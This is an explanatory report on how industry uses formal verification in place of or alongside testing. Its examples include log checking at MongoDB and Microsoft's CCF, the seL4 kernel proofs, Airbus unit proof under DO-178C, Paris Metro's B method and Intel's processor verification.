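Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, still thinks log checking is worthwhile. He would now resolve each mismatch immediately and log network messages, which are easier to observe than the server's internal state. MongoDB has meanwhile expanded its use of generated tests. *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes 87,143 tests of MongoDB's storage engine, generated from a specification with two keys and two transactions. Generating and running them takes about 40 minutes. The post doesn't mention any bugs the tests found or decisions they changed.

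### How Microsoft made log checking work

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs applications on cloud machines that customers do not have to trust. These machines elect a leader and agree on a list of transactions using a heavily modified version of the Raft protocol. CCF posed much the same problem as MongoDB because it already had 63,000 lines of C++ code (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024, *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*).

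CCF had a test driver that ran the machines' steps in a controlled order and simulated network faults. This let the team use one clock for every event. The engineers also left some values out of the logs. TLC can fill in the missing values because it accepts a log if everything in the log matches at least one run that the specification allows. Adding the logging took about a day, but getting most of the logs to match the specification took two engineer-months, including time spent improving TLC.

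The wider verification effort exposed five serious safety bugs and one serious liveness bug in the protocol. The team fixed all six before they affected customers.

Model checking found the first bug after 48 hours on a machine with 128 cores. While CCF is replacing some of its machines, a new leader should need a majority of the old group and a majority of the new group. CCF required only a majority of the two groups combined. If four new machines were replacing three old ones, the new machines would be a majority of the seven and could elect a leader without any votes from the old group, while the old group elected another. CCF's operators had so far avoided the problem because they had added or removed only one machine at a time.

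Log checking led to another bug. A CCF leader tracks how much of the transaction list each follower has. In the specification, this figure stayed the same when a follower rejected a message, but the logs showed that it could fall in the real system. Engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code. TLC then simulated random runs of the design and found a 34-state counterexample. The engineers turned this into a test of the real code, which confirmed that a leader could wrongly treat transactions as committed.

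The team's first repair for a third bug passed every test and went into the code. Months later, the work on log checking required a more accurate description of that part of the protocol. Simulation then showed that the repair could break safety, so the team had to fix the bug again.

Because of these results, the team invested more in log checking and ran it automatically as the code changed. Once the specification matched the code, engineers treated the specification as the authority for new work, including a message that lets a departing leader nominate its successor. Exhaustive model checking was too slow to run with every change unless they severely restricted the model's size, so they relied on simulation with a time limit.

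TLC took four seconds to find a 12-step counterexample in which an outdated leader answered a read without including the latest write. The team decided that this was acceptable for most applications, kept the code as it was, and planned to use the specification to explain the guarantee more clearly.

Howard and colleagues say that people first spotted many of the bugs without the log checker, while writing the specification and comparing it with the code. They then used the tools to confirm suspicions that were too complicated to work through on a whiteboard.

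### Checking logs from running services

AWS built PObserve in 2023 to check logs from both real services and tests. According to P's documentation, service teams had repeatedly asked how a checked design related to the code they shipped. Engineers write a parser that turns existing log entries into timestamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all the machines and checks them against properties stated in P.

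For the two-copy store, one property might be that the backup records each write before the customer receives an acknowledgement. Sorting by time can cause mistakes if the machines' clocks disagree. If the backup's clock is 5 milliseconds slow, a write recorded 2 milliseconds after the acknowledgement will appear to have been recorded 3 milliseconds before it. PObserve would then miss the violation unless the engineers had corrected for the clock difference.

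Brooker and Desai argue that checking real logs makes a specification much more valuable. But neither they nor P's documentation give an example of a bug PObserve found or a decision it changed, so on the public evidence PObserve does not yet meet this report's test.

Engineers can also find more bugs by making tests produce more unusual runs. In deterministic simulation, they run a distributed system on a simulator that controls its timing, the order of its messages and every other source of randomness. They can make a machine fail at a chosen point and replay the same run later. Brooker and Desai say that AWS uses this method widely.

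The maintainers of etcd, a database that the cloud-management system Kubernetes depends on, have also adopted it. CNCF's *Autonomous testing of etcd's robustness* (2025) explains that they wrote new tests after problems with version 3.5, then added a simulation platform from the company Antithesis. Those problems prompted the change, rather than a formal result. Davis reports a joint project with Antithesis that aims to combine simulation with conformance checking.

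### What these checks can miss

| Method | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ShardStore's reference models | Results and stored data for generated operations | Code that the generated operations never reach, and crashes during simultaneous requests |
| MongoDB's generated tests | Results for every case within a small limit | Bugs that need more users, more changes or longer lists |
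| CCF's log checking | Each logged step of a test with the whole design | Runs that no test produces, and errors in values left out of the log |
| PObserve | Events in a service's logs with chosen properties | Departures from the design that have not yet broken one of those properties |

After an engineer added a cache (a store of recently used data) to ShardStore, its checks missed one bug in the code that handles data missing from the cache. Every test made the cache very large, so the data was almost always in it and the tests rarely reached that code. A human reviewer found the bug, and the tests found it too when the team made the cache smaller. The team now measures which parts of the code its tests reach.

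Log checking can also be too permissive. CCF's logs record the length of each machine's list of transactions but not the transactions themselves, so a list of the right length could pass even if its contents were wrong. Davis and Schvimer knew in 2020 that they could leave values out, but they worried that this would hide bugs.

Comparing the code with the specification also can't reveal a mistake that both share. Hirschhorn copied the endless loop from C++ into TLA+ without noticing it, so the two matched. He found the bug only because he also checked the specification itself.

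When the code and the specification disagree, somebody has to decide which to change. Davis and colleagues could repair the code, change the specification, avoid the behaviour in tests or edit the logs, and they often chose a workaround because it was quicker. ShardStore's engineers had less freedom to use workarounds, because a failed check blocked the release.

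## What did designing for proof change in the seL4 kernel?

Log checking and generated tests cover only the runs that somebody produces. In 2009 a team in Sydney proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification in every possible run. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) write in *seL4* that, to their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof took much longer than writing the kernel, so the engineers had a strong incentive to choose designs that were easy to prove correct. They often did, although some of the designs that helped most had other origins.

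### A kernel small enough to prove

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where software has unlimited access to the hardware. Any bug there can crash or expose the whole machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible by leaving file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. It also stops those programs from interfering with each other.

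In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. It runs threads, gives programs separate memory, passes messages between them and checks their capabilities. A capability combines a reference to something the kernel manages, such as a thread, with a right to use it. For example, a program can stop a thread only if it holds a capability to that thread.

seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, whose designers had been keeping kernels small since the 1990s. Proof gave them another reason to do so. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

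### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The part that decides which thread runs next shows how they differ.

| Description | Size | How the kernel chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | Search the queues from highest to lowest priority and take the first ready thread |
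| C code | 8,700 lines | Do the same search using arrays and pointers |

Engineers wrote the executable specification as a 5,700-line prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. A tool then translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The prototype could run real programs on simulated hardware, but it depended on supporting software that was much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify. So the engineers rewrote the prototype by hand in C, which also let them tune it for speed.

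Two refinement proofs connect the three descriptions. Each uses a relation *R* that pairs states of the more detailed description with states of the more abstract one. The team had to prove that if *R* pairs a detailed state *s* with an abstract state *σ*, and the detailed kernel can move from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract kernel can move from *σ* to some *σ′* that *R* pairs with *s′*. This is easy for the choice of thread, because the abstract kernel may choose any ready thread, including the first one in the queues. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

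The proof assumes that programs can change any memory they can access in any way, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It shows that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer. In 2009 it assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, cache management and 1,200 lines of start-up code were all correct. Researchers later proved that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors, so the proof no longer has to assume a correct compiler for them (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

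One team designed the kernel and another proved it correct. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone say in *Experience Report* (2009) that the proof team alone would have designed a "much more elegant, but much more useless microkernel". The proof work also influenced the designers. The translation tool handled only part of Haskell, so "How would we write this in Haskell?" became a regular question in design meetings, and the designers began to favour ideas that were easy to formalise.

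### Which design choices came from the proof?

If a kernel can switch to another task when it is halfway through the first, the proof must show that the half-finished state is safe for anything that might run next and that the first task can safely resume. seL4 mostly avoids this problem by handling one event at a time from start to finish, so it needs only one stack (the memory that keeps track of unfinished function calls) instead of one for each thread.

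Klein and colleagues say they chose this design to avoid complicating the proof. But they note that earlier L4 kernels had mostly avoided interruptions for speed, and that newer ones had switched to a single stack to save memory. The team might well have made the same choice without a proof.

The proof had a clearer effect on how seL4 handles interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention. The kernel checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it abandons the current operation, handles the interrupt as a new event and then restarts the operation, including all its initial checks. The kernel could instead have switched interrupts on briefly at safe moments, or ignored them until it had finished its work. Ignoring them would have made the proof simpler, but some devices would have had to wait too long. Klein and colleagues name these alternatives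 and say that they chose polling to simplify the proof, so the decision meets the report's test.

To restart the deletion of a large object, the kernel needs a record of how much it has already deleted. If it kept this record in the program's registers, the program could tamper with it. The kernel therefore stores the record in the last capability that refers to the object, which the designers call a "zombie". If another thread tries to delete the same object, it continues from the recorded point. This design makes restarted deletions easier to prove correct, but security would have been a reason to protect the record even without the proof.

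A separate formal analysis later led engineers to change where seL4 checks for interrupts. Researchers used sound static analysis to calculate the longest time the kernel could take to respond to an interrupt. Klein (2012), in *L4.verified 3 years later*, reports that this limit was initially over a second, and that ruling out impossible paths by hand reduced it to 600 milliseconds. Engineers then added more interrupt checks within long operations, and the calculated limit fell to 0.378 milliseconds.

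seL4's approach to memory is its most unusual feature. After starting up, the kernel never allocates memory on its own account. A program that wants a new thread, for instance, has to give the kernel some of its own free memory to hold the thread's data. The proof only has to show that the kernel carries out such requests correctly, and doesn't have to show that anyone's plan for sharing memory is sensible.

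In 2009 Klein and colleagues wrote that they had chosen this design mostly to guarantee how much memory the kernel would use, and that it also helped the proof. In a later blog post, *seL4 Design Principles* (2020), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, emphasises security and calls the memory model the "core enabler" of the security proofs. Both can be true, because a design chosen for another reason can still make proofs possible, but the earlier account is better evidence of the original motive.

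Drivers are a simpler case, since L4 kernels traditionally ran them as ordinary programs outside the kernel. But many devices can write directly to memory, and Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, warns that a faulty driver for such a device could still overwrite the kernel.

Heiser's post describes two features of the original L4 that would also have been hard to verify. One let the kernel copy long messages between programs, which could cause a memory fault while the kernel was running. The other, a way of storing data about threads, had a similar problem. L4's designers had already dropped both to make their kernels simpler and faster, so he concludes that verification "did not force an inferior design".

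Proof shaped the kernel most clearly through the rules for writing C. Programmers could not take a pointer to a local variable, which is a common way to return a large result from a function. If such pointers existed, any write to memory might change a local variable, and the proof would have to rule this out each time. The programmers mostly avoided passing results this way, and used pointers to global variables where they had to. They also gave up `goto` statements and function pointers, which let a program choose which function to call as it runs. Klein and colleagues call the rules a compromise between convenience for the proof and the "hoops the kernel programmers were willing to jump through".

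### What the proof found

Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these changes fixed bugs, such as missing checks on what a program had passed to the kernel. The rest made the proof easier. Some of those altered what users would see, for instance by changing the order in which the kernel checks a request and therefore which error it reports first.

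Around 80% of the work at this stage went into proving invariants. A typical invariant is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. According to Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, the two teams found many bugs while discussing whether a new invariant was true.

Student projects and a version for Intel processors had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to update the code. In one place, for example, the programmer had checked for zero to see whether no interrupt was waiting, but the value for that on this hardware is 0xFF. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

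Comparing 144 defects with 16 overstates the benefit of the proof. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone say the team had not tested the C code in much detail because it was going to be verified anyway. They add that testing could have revealed each defect if somebody had thought of the right test. The decision to cut back on testing is a well-documented effect of the planned proof.

A later proof of confidentiality, the property that no program can learn another's data without permission, led to a change in how seL4 schedules threads. The abstract specification allowed the kernel to pick any ready thread. A kernel could satisfy this specification while basing its choice on a secret in one program's memory, and another program could then work out the secret from when it got to run. The team spent 18.5 person-months replacing such free choices with definite rules and updating the proofs. They also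 spent nearly two person-months changing the scheduler itself, because its decisions could leak information between programs.

The same proof revealed other ways information could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues (2014) dealt with these by specifying how users must configure the kernel, without changing the code.

### Proof and speed

Programs on a microkernel exchange messages constantly, so slow message passing would make seL4 impractical. At the start, Heiser told the team that he would not consider the project a success if seL4 was more than 10% slower than their fastest kernel.

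In 2009 a one-way message in seL4 took 224 processor cycles, about 9% more than the 206 in OKL4, a related kernel with a message path written by hand in assembly code. The team had not yet proved seL4's "fast path", the optimised code behind this result, correct. When they did, they found errors in a few rare cases, and the extra checks to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. More optimisation brought it down to 227.

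By 2014 the team also had an unverified version that took 188 cycles. They saw no fundamental obstacle to proving it, but the fast path changed often and many of the improvements were small, so repeating the proof wasn't always worthwhile. Users of the verified kernel had to wait for some improvements or do without them. Heiser wrote in 2020 that seL4 had since become faster than all the group's earlier kernels.

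### What it costs to change a proved kernel

Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and proving the code correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 were specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar team could write and verify a new kernel in 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof.

Every later change to the verified code also requires updating the proof, and the size of the code change doesn't reliably predict how long the proof update takes.

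| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines a few existing ones | One day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

A reply capability lets a program answer one request, and the kernel deletes the capability after the reply. Before seL4 had reply capabilities, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in carefully controlled situations. With reply capabilities, it had to do both while passing messages. The team had to prove that the conditions for doing this safely held in many new places. Some of the conditions did not hold, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

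The difficulty of verification affects which features seL4 gets. Heiser says its developers sometimes reject outsiders' suggestions as too hard to verify, which can frustrate the people who made them. Even experienced kernel engineers often can't predict how hard a proof will be, so they consult the proof engineers before changing the kernel. If problems come up later in the proof, they may change the code again, or even the way programs call the kernel.

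The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* allows a new feature into the main version only if engineers have verified it or it leaves the verified configurations unchanged. Support for mixed-criticality systems has waited a long time. In these systems, urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor, and the kernel limits how much time each can use. In *seL4 in Australia*, Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020) expected the proof for this feature to be finished in early 2020, but Heiser now expects it in 2027.

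According to slides from Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's verification, engineers can already use this version without the proof, but it cannot become the default until the existing proofs cover it. The slides also list several parts of the work that still needed funding, so the delay is not due to technical difficulty alone.

The proof also saves some work. Klein and colleagues point out that engineers no longer need to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which is normally one of the most common reasons for changing it.

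### The helicopter trial

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in HACMS, a programme to protect vehicles from cyberattacks. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional attackers broke into its original software and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and sends commands to the flight computer. The original was one large application running on Linux. The engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which brought no security benefit by itself. Next they split it into separate parts that could communicate only through narrow channels. Finally, they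 rewrote the most critical parts, including the code that decrypts and authenticates commands, in a language whose type system prevents many kinds of crash. They left the camera software on Linux and expected it to have weaknesses.

In February 2017 the attackers tried again during a flight with a safety pilot on board. They had all the code and documentation and full control of the camera's virtual machine. They also used a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight. The camera software could send false data to the program managing the mission, but that program checked what it received, and seL4 blocked every other route.

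The trial is good evidence that the new design worked much better than the old one. It is weaker evidence of how much the proof contributed, because Boeing had changed several things at once and nobody repeated the attack on the same design with an unverified microkernel. The proof gave the engineers a reason to leave vulnerable Linux software next to critical code, since they could rely on the kernel to keep the two apart. But the argument that the whole helicopter was secure remained partly informal.

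Heiser reports that seL4 also runs in national security systems and, since 2024, in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO. He admits that it is hard to use, and that most successful projects have either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. He does not give the customers' reasons for choosing seL4, so these deployments are not evidence that the proof changed their decisions.

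### What the proofs cover in 2026

The proofs apply to particular processors and settings, and some prove more than others. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists most of them. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* covers the proofs of compiled code, and a recent announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, reports a further proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm chips.

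| Processor | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, apart from the fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, apart from the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

Integrity here means that a program cannot change data without permission. Barry (2026) explained in a conference talk that extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm required new techniques. The 64-bit Arm version of the kernel supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, and it can leave some of their data in the processor's registers when it switches to another program.

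All these proofs assume that seL4 runs on a single processor core. Heiser, Klein and Andronick explained in 2020 that the multicore version was difficult to verify because, for speed, its cores often use the same data at the same time. Researchers are now working on a "multikernel", in which each core has its own copy of the kernel. Lewis (2024) says they want to reuse as much as possible of the existing proof, which has grown to over a million lines.

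The analysis of response times became outdated after Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. Heiser's group has recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors. The confidentiality proof still doesn't cover leaks through timing, though *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards covering them.

People did most of the work on seL4's proofs by guiding a proof assistant step by step. The project is now trying to automate more of this work, starting with the proofs needed for each new hardware platform. Automatic tools may also be able to verify much of LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4. Most of the components in one example system have fewer than 500 lines of code, and because seL4 isolates them from each other, a tool can check each one separately. Heiser expects the verification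 of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

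## Where has proof replaced testing in aircraft, railways and processors?

The seL4 team cut back on testing because it planned to prove its code correct, and it didn't need outside approval to do so. Aircraft manufacturers, however, need a certification authority to approve their software, and for many years the authorities expected most of the evidence to come from tests. Airbus therefore had to argue in detail that a proof could serve the same purpose as testing.

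### What the rules require

Authorities use the DO-178C standard to assess software for commercial aircraft. It replaced the 1992 standard, DO-178B, in late 2011. It lets engineers choose how they develop software but sets objectives for each stage. Engineers start with high-level requirements for the software as a whole, then derive an architecture and low-level requirements, which at Airbus describe individual functions. Programmers then write source code, and a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that the processor runs.

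At each stage, engineers review the result against the previous stage's result. They also test the object code against both levels of requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise, called structural coverage. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program acknowledges a write only when the primary is running and the backup has the data, three tests are enough. Both conditions are true in one test, only the first is true in another, and only the second is true in the third. Poor coverage can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

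*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities. It also reports that since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements. Testing was working well by that measure, so manufacturers had more reason to hope that proof would cut costs than that it would make aircraft safer.

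### What takes the place of coverage

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets engineers use formal analysis in place of some tests. Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities.

| Activity | What engineers must show | How Airbus does it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Each requirement has been fully verified, and every assumption is justified | Prove every property and verify every assumption |
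| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output | A prover checks that every input is covered, and engineers check that every output has a definite value |
| Dataflow | No output depends on an input in a way the design did not intend | A tool extracts the flow of data from the code, and engineers compare it with the design |
| Extraneous | No code exists without a requirement | Engineers search for unreachable code by hand |

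DO-333 requires a non-formal method for the last activity because it is mathematically impossible to build a tool that finds all unreachable code without a great many false alarms. A practical tool would have to miss some unreachable code, and DO-178C accepts only sound tools.

The four activities can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. This limit matters because, according to Moy and Ledinot, errors in software already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

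### One function at Airbus

Airbus started replacing tests about ten years before DO-333 existed. Since 2002 it has used "unit proof" for some of its most critical software instead of unit tests, in which an engineer runs a single function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Airbus first used Caveat, a proof tool from the French research organisation CEA, and later began moving to Frama-C, a newer CEA platform.

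In unit proof, an engineer writes each function's low-level requirements while designing the software, as a contract in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The contract states which conditions the function's inputs are assumed to meet and which conditions its outputs must meet. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract.

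Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give an example from a driver for a device that copies data without using the main processor. The function reports whether a transfer has finished. It reads a status register in which one bit, *b*, means "busy" and another, *e*, means "error". If *r* is the function's result, the contract is:

```
b           =>  r = BUSY
~b /\ e     =>  r = ERROR
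~b /\ ~e    =>  r = OK
```

The function must also read the register exactly once, because a second read might return a different value if the transfer had finished in the meantime.

The C code first sets *r* to OK. If *b* is set, it changes *r* to BUSY, and otherwise, if *e* is set, it changes *r* to ERROR. To prove this correct, the tool works backwards from the contract to find what must be true before each statement. If *Q* is the condition the code must guarantee, and wp(*S*, *Q*) is the weakest condition that ensures *Q* holds after statement *S*, the rule for a choice is

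wp(if *b* then *S* else *T*, *Q*) = (*b* ⇒ wp(*S*, *Q*)) ∧ (¬*b* ⇒ wp(*T*, *Q*)).

In the branch where *b* is true, the code sets *r* to BUSY, so the tool replaces *r* with BUSY throughout the contract. The first line becomes "BUSY = BUSY", and the other two lines hold automatically because they apply only when *b* is false. The remaining branches work the same way, and Frama-C completes the proof without help.

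Suppose the programmer had checked the error bit before the busy bit. An engineer might test the function with only the busy bit set, only the error bit set, and neither set. The faulty code would pass all three tests, which would achieve full structural coverage. But if both bits were set, the function would return ERROR when the contract requires BUSY, so the proof would fail and expose the mistake.

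The example also shows why the contract has to be complete. The contract's three lines cover all four combinations of *b* and *e* without overlapping. If the engineer had left out the last line, a function that returned BUSY after every successful transfer would have passed.

### Getting the proof accepted

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative, so Airbus had to agree with the certification authorities that it could use unit proof to comply with the standard. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the authorities needed evidence that the properties covered all the code's behaviour. Airbus supplied it through a mixture of formal proof and human review.

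Airbus also had to account for compiler errors. Unit tests can catch these because they run the object code, but a proof about C code cannot. Engineers therefore analysed the object code to make sure that the compiler, with the options they had chosen, preserved what they had proved. They also had to qualify the proof tool, Caveat, by running it on a set of representative cases and checking its answers, so an authority's trust in these proofs still rests partly on tests.

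Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, report that unit proof replaced unit testing for a critical application on the A380 airliner. Only the design stage and the checking of individual functions had to change. Airbus later used unit proof for parts of the software on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner. These are strong examples of a decision to replace testing with proof, because unit testing was already established and Airbus had to justify the change to a regulator.

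Much of the software still needed testing. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it tested whether the functions worked together to meet them. It also still tested timing and how the software interacted with the hardware. When Airbus proves a function, it replaces any other functions that function calls with simple stand-ins, so the proof cannot show that the programmer has understood what those other functions do.

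Souyris and colleagues point out another reason to keep some tests. Manufacturers often develop a new aircraft's hardware and software at the same time, and running many software tests on that hardware also exposes hardware faults. A team may miss some of these faults if it drops tests that are redundant for checking the software.

### How much did Airbus save?

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work on the compiler. The saving comes mainly from easier maintenance, since engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change. They give no figure for the saving.

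Brahmi and colleagues at Airbus reported in 2018 that verification accounted for about 70% of software development costs, and that formal techniques had so far had only a limited effect on efficiency. Most designs were still informal, so engineers spent a lot of time preparing inputs for the tools.

Airbus responded by making formal contracts part of its normal design process. A compiler turns each contract into either a proof task or a test program, so engineers can switch between proof and testing without rewriting the requirements. They can prove about 90% of the code. For the rest, such as assembly code, they choose the test inputs and tools automate most of the other testing work.

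About 90% of the proofs finish automatically once engineers supply invariants for any loops. Frama-C's developers had been working to raise this share, and *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes a collaboration with industry to automate nearly all of the tool's proofs.

Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. It had not reached this goal. Brahmi and colleagues expected a saving of about 50% on the first two projects, both medium-sized, but had no definite measurements yet. The evidence that Airbus dropped unit tests is therefore much better than the evidence of how much money this saved.

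### Dassault's robustness proofs

Since 2004, a group at Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, has experimented with proving that flight-control software works correctly even when it receives abnormal inputs. The software contains a few hundred assertions, conditions that must always hold at particular points in the program. Most require a number to stay within a certain range.

Dassault's engineers use Frama-C to calculate the range of values that each variable can take, a technique called abstract interpretation. For example, if an input lies between −10 and 10, and the program doubles it and adds 5, the result lies between −15 and 25. The engineers start from wider input ranges to cover abnormal conditions. They prove about 85% of the assertions by abstract interpretation and the rest by deductive proof, with the help of automatic provers.

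Dassault had never tested for these failures, by Moy and Ledinot's own account, although they present this work as an alternative to testing. The company had considered such tests costly and inconclusive, so its engineers had checked the assertions by hand, which took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the formal analysis takes about as long, so it saves nothing on the first release. For later releases, the team that checks the software can mostly rerun the analysis on its own, saving roughly a person-month each time. Larger changes to the algorithms may require an expert's help again.

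### From analysing programs to trusting the compiler

Airbus uses several kinds of sound analysis to show that a whole program will finish in time and will not crash, because contracts for individual functions do not establish either property.

Astrée checks for errors such as division by zero, numbers too large to store and reads past the end of an array. Its developers specialised it for control software generated from diagrams, which Airbus uses widely. On such programs it raises almost no false alarms, and it can analyse 500,000 lines of code quickly enough for industrial use. Before Astrée, Airbus relied on coding rules, tests and reviews to prevent these errors.

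Another tool, aiT, calculates an upper limit on how long each task can take by analysing the object code together with a model of the processor. On the most critical systems, engineers fix the order of the tasks in advance, so they mainly need to know that each one will finish within its slot. Measuring running times cannot establish this, because the slowest case might never occur in the measurements. If the processor model is right, aiT's limit is never below the true maximum, though it may be above it. Airbus uses the results as evidence for certification.

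These analyses also support the unit proofs. For example, Frama-C can prove more functions automatically if it assumes that calculations never overflow, and Astrée can check that assumption. A third tool, Fluctuat, calculates how large rounding errors can become. If they are small enough, engineers can use real numbers in their proofs instead of the processor's approximations.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the C source prescribes. In 2018 Airbus was introducing CompCert so that it could use compiler optimisations in its most critical software and avoid the separate analysis of object code. Brahmi and colleagues also planned to apply the new development process to a redesigned computer for ATR's regional aircraft.

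The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that its compiler had passed qualification for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation. For the first time, a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certifying critical avionics software under DO-178C and DO-333. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) states that proofs about source code can now replace certain tests of object code. AbsInt sells CompCert. Its announcement is good evidence of what manufacturers may now do, but it does not name any tests that the ATR project dropped or show how much testing manufacturers have avoided.

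### Finding errors before there is code to test

Rockwell Collins, a US avionics company, used model checking at an earlier stage. Its engineers often designed software as diagrams in tools such as Simulink. The company and researchers at the University of Minnesota built programs that translated these diagrams into the languages of several model checkers. Designers could then check the same diagrams they used to generate code.

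The largest published application was a window manager for cockpit displays. This software decides what appears on each screen and, if a component fails, moves the most important information to a screen that still works. The design had five main parts, the largest of which could reach 1.5 × 10³⁷ states. The model checker could handle this because the design used only yes/no values and short lists of options, which let the checker represent huge sets of states compactly.

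The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, the developers were rerunning the checks after every change. Fixing an error at the design stage takes relatively little work because nobody has to revise finished code or retest it.

The US Air Force then sponsored a comparison between model checking and testing. Two teams worked from the same requirements for part of the flight-control software that Lockheed Martin had developed for an unmanned aircraft. The model-checking team examined 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testing team found none, but it worked for only about half as long and did not run a full test programme. None of the 12 errors was in the two most serious categories, the only ones that can affect flight safety, and three concerned requirements that the developers had not implemented yet. The comparison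 suggests that model checking was better at finding rare combinations of failures, but it doesn't show that a normal test campaign would have missed them.

A later project examined the calculations that move an aircraft's control surfaces. The tools could not reason about floating-point numbers, the format that computers normally use for fractions, so the engineers converted them to a less precise format. That made the analysis unsound, so a successful check no longer proved anything about the original design. The engineers could still confirm each counterexample in the original, and they found and corrected five errors. Rockwell Collins used these checks to repair designs and reduce later rework, but did not claim that they made unit tests unnecessary.

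### A metro without unit tests

On the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers dropped unit tests for safety-critical software they had developed with the B method. With B, engineers start from an abstract specification and gradually turn it into a program. Airbus's programmers instead write a function and then prove that it satisfies a contract.

Suppose the specification states that a train's doors may open only when the train has stopped at a platform. The next version might add sensors for the train's speed and position, and a later one the exact order of the calculations. A refinement proof shows that each version satisfies the previous one. The final version is simple enough for a tool to translate into ordinary code. Unit tests would mostly check whether each piece of code matches its design, which the refinement proofs have already established. The engineers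 still had to test the complete system, because the proofs relied on the assumptions that the original specification was correct and that the trains and track equipment behaved as expected.

RATP, the operator of the Paris Métro, promoted and supported the B method from its early days. Siemens and Alstom later adopted it for automatic metro systems around the world. Both reused existing B models where they could, which made the original effort more worthwhile.

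Other companies may have made similar decisions without publicising them. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that developers of safety- and security-critical systems routinely use their own formal tools but publish little about them.

### Intel's execution cluster

Intel replaced testing with proof on a larger scale. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how Intel made proof the main method of checking the Core i7's execution cluster before manufacture. This cluster does the calculations in each core, and it had to carry out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations that make up a program's instructions.

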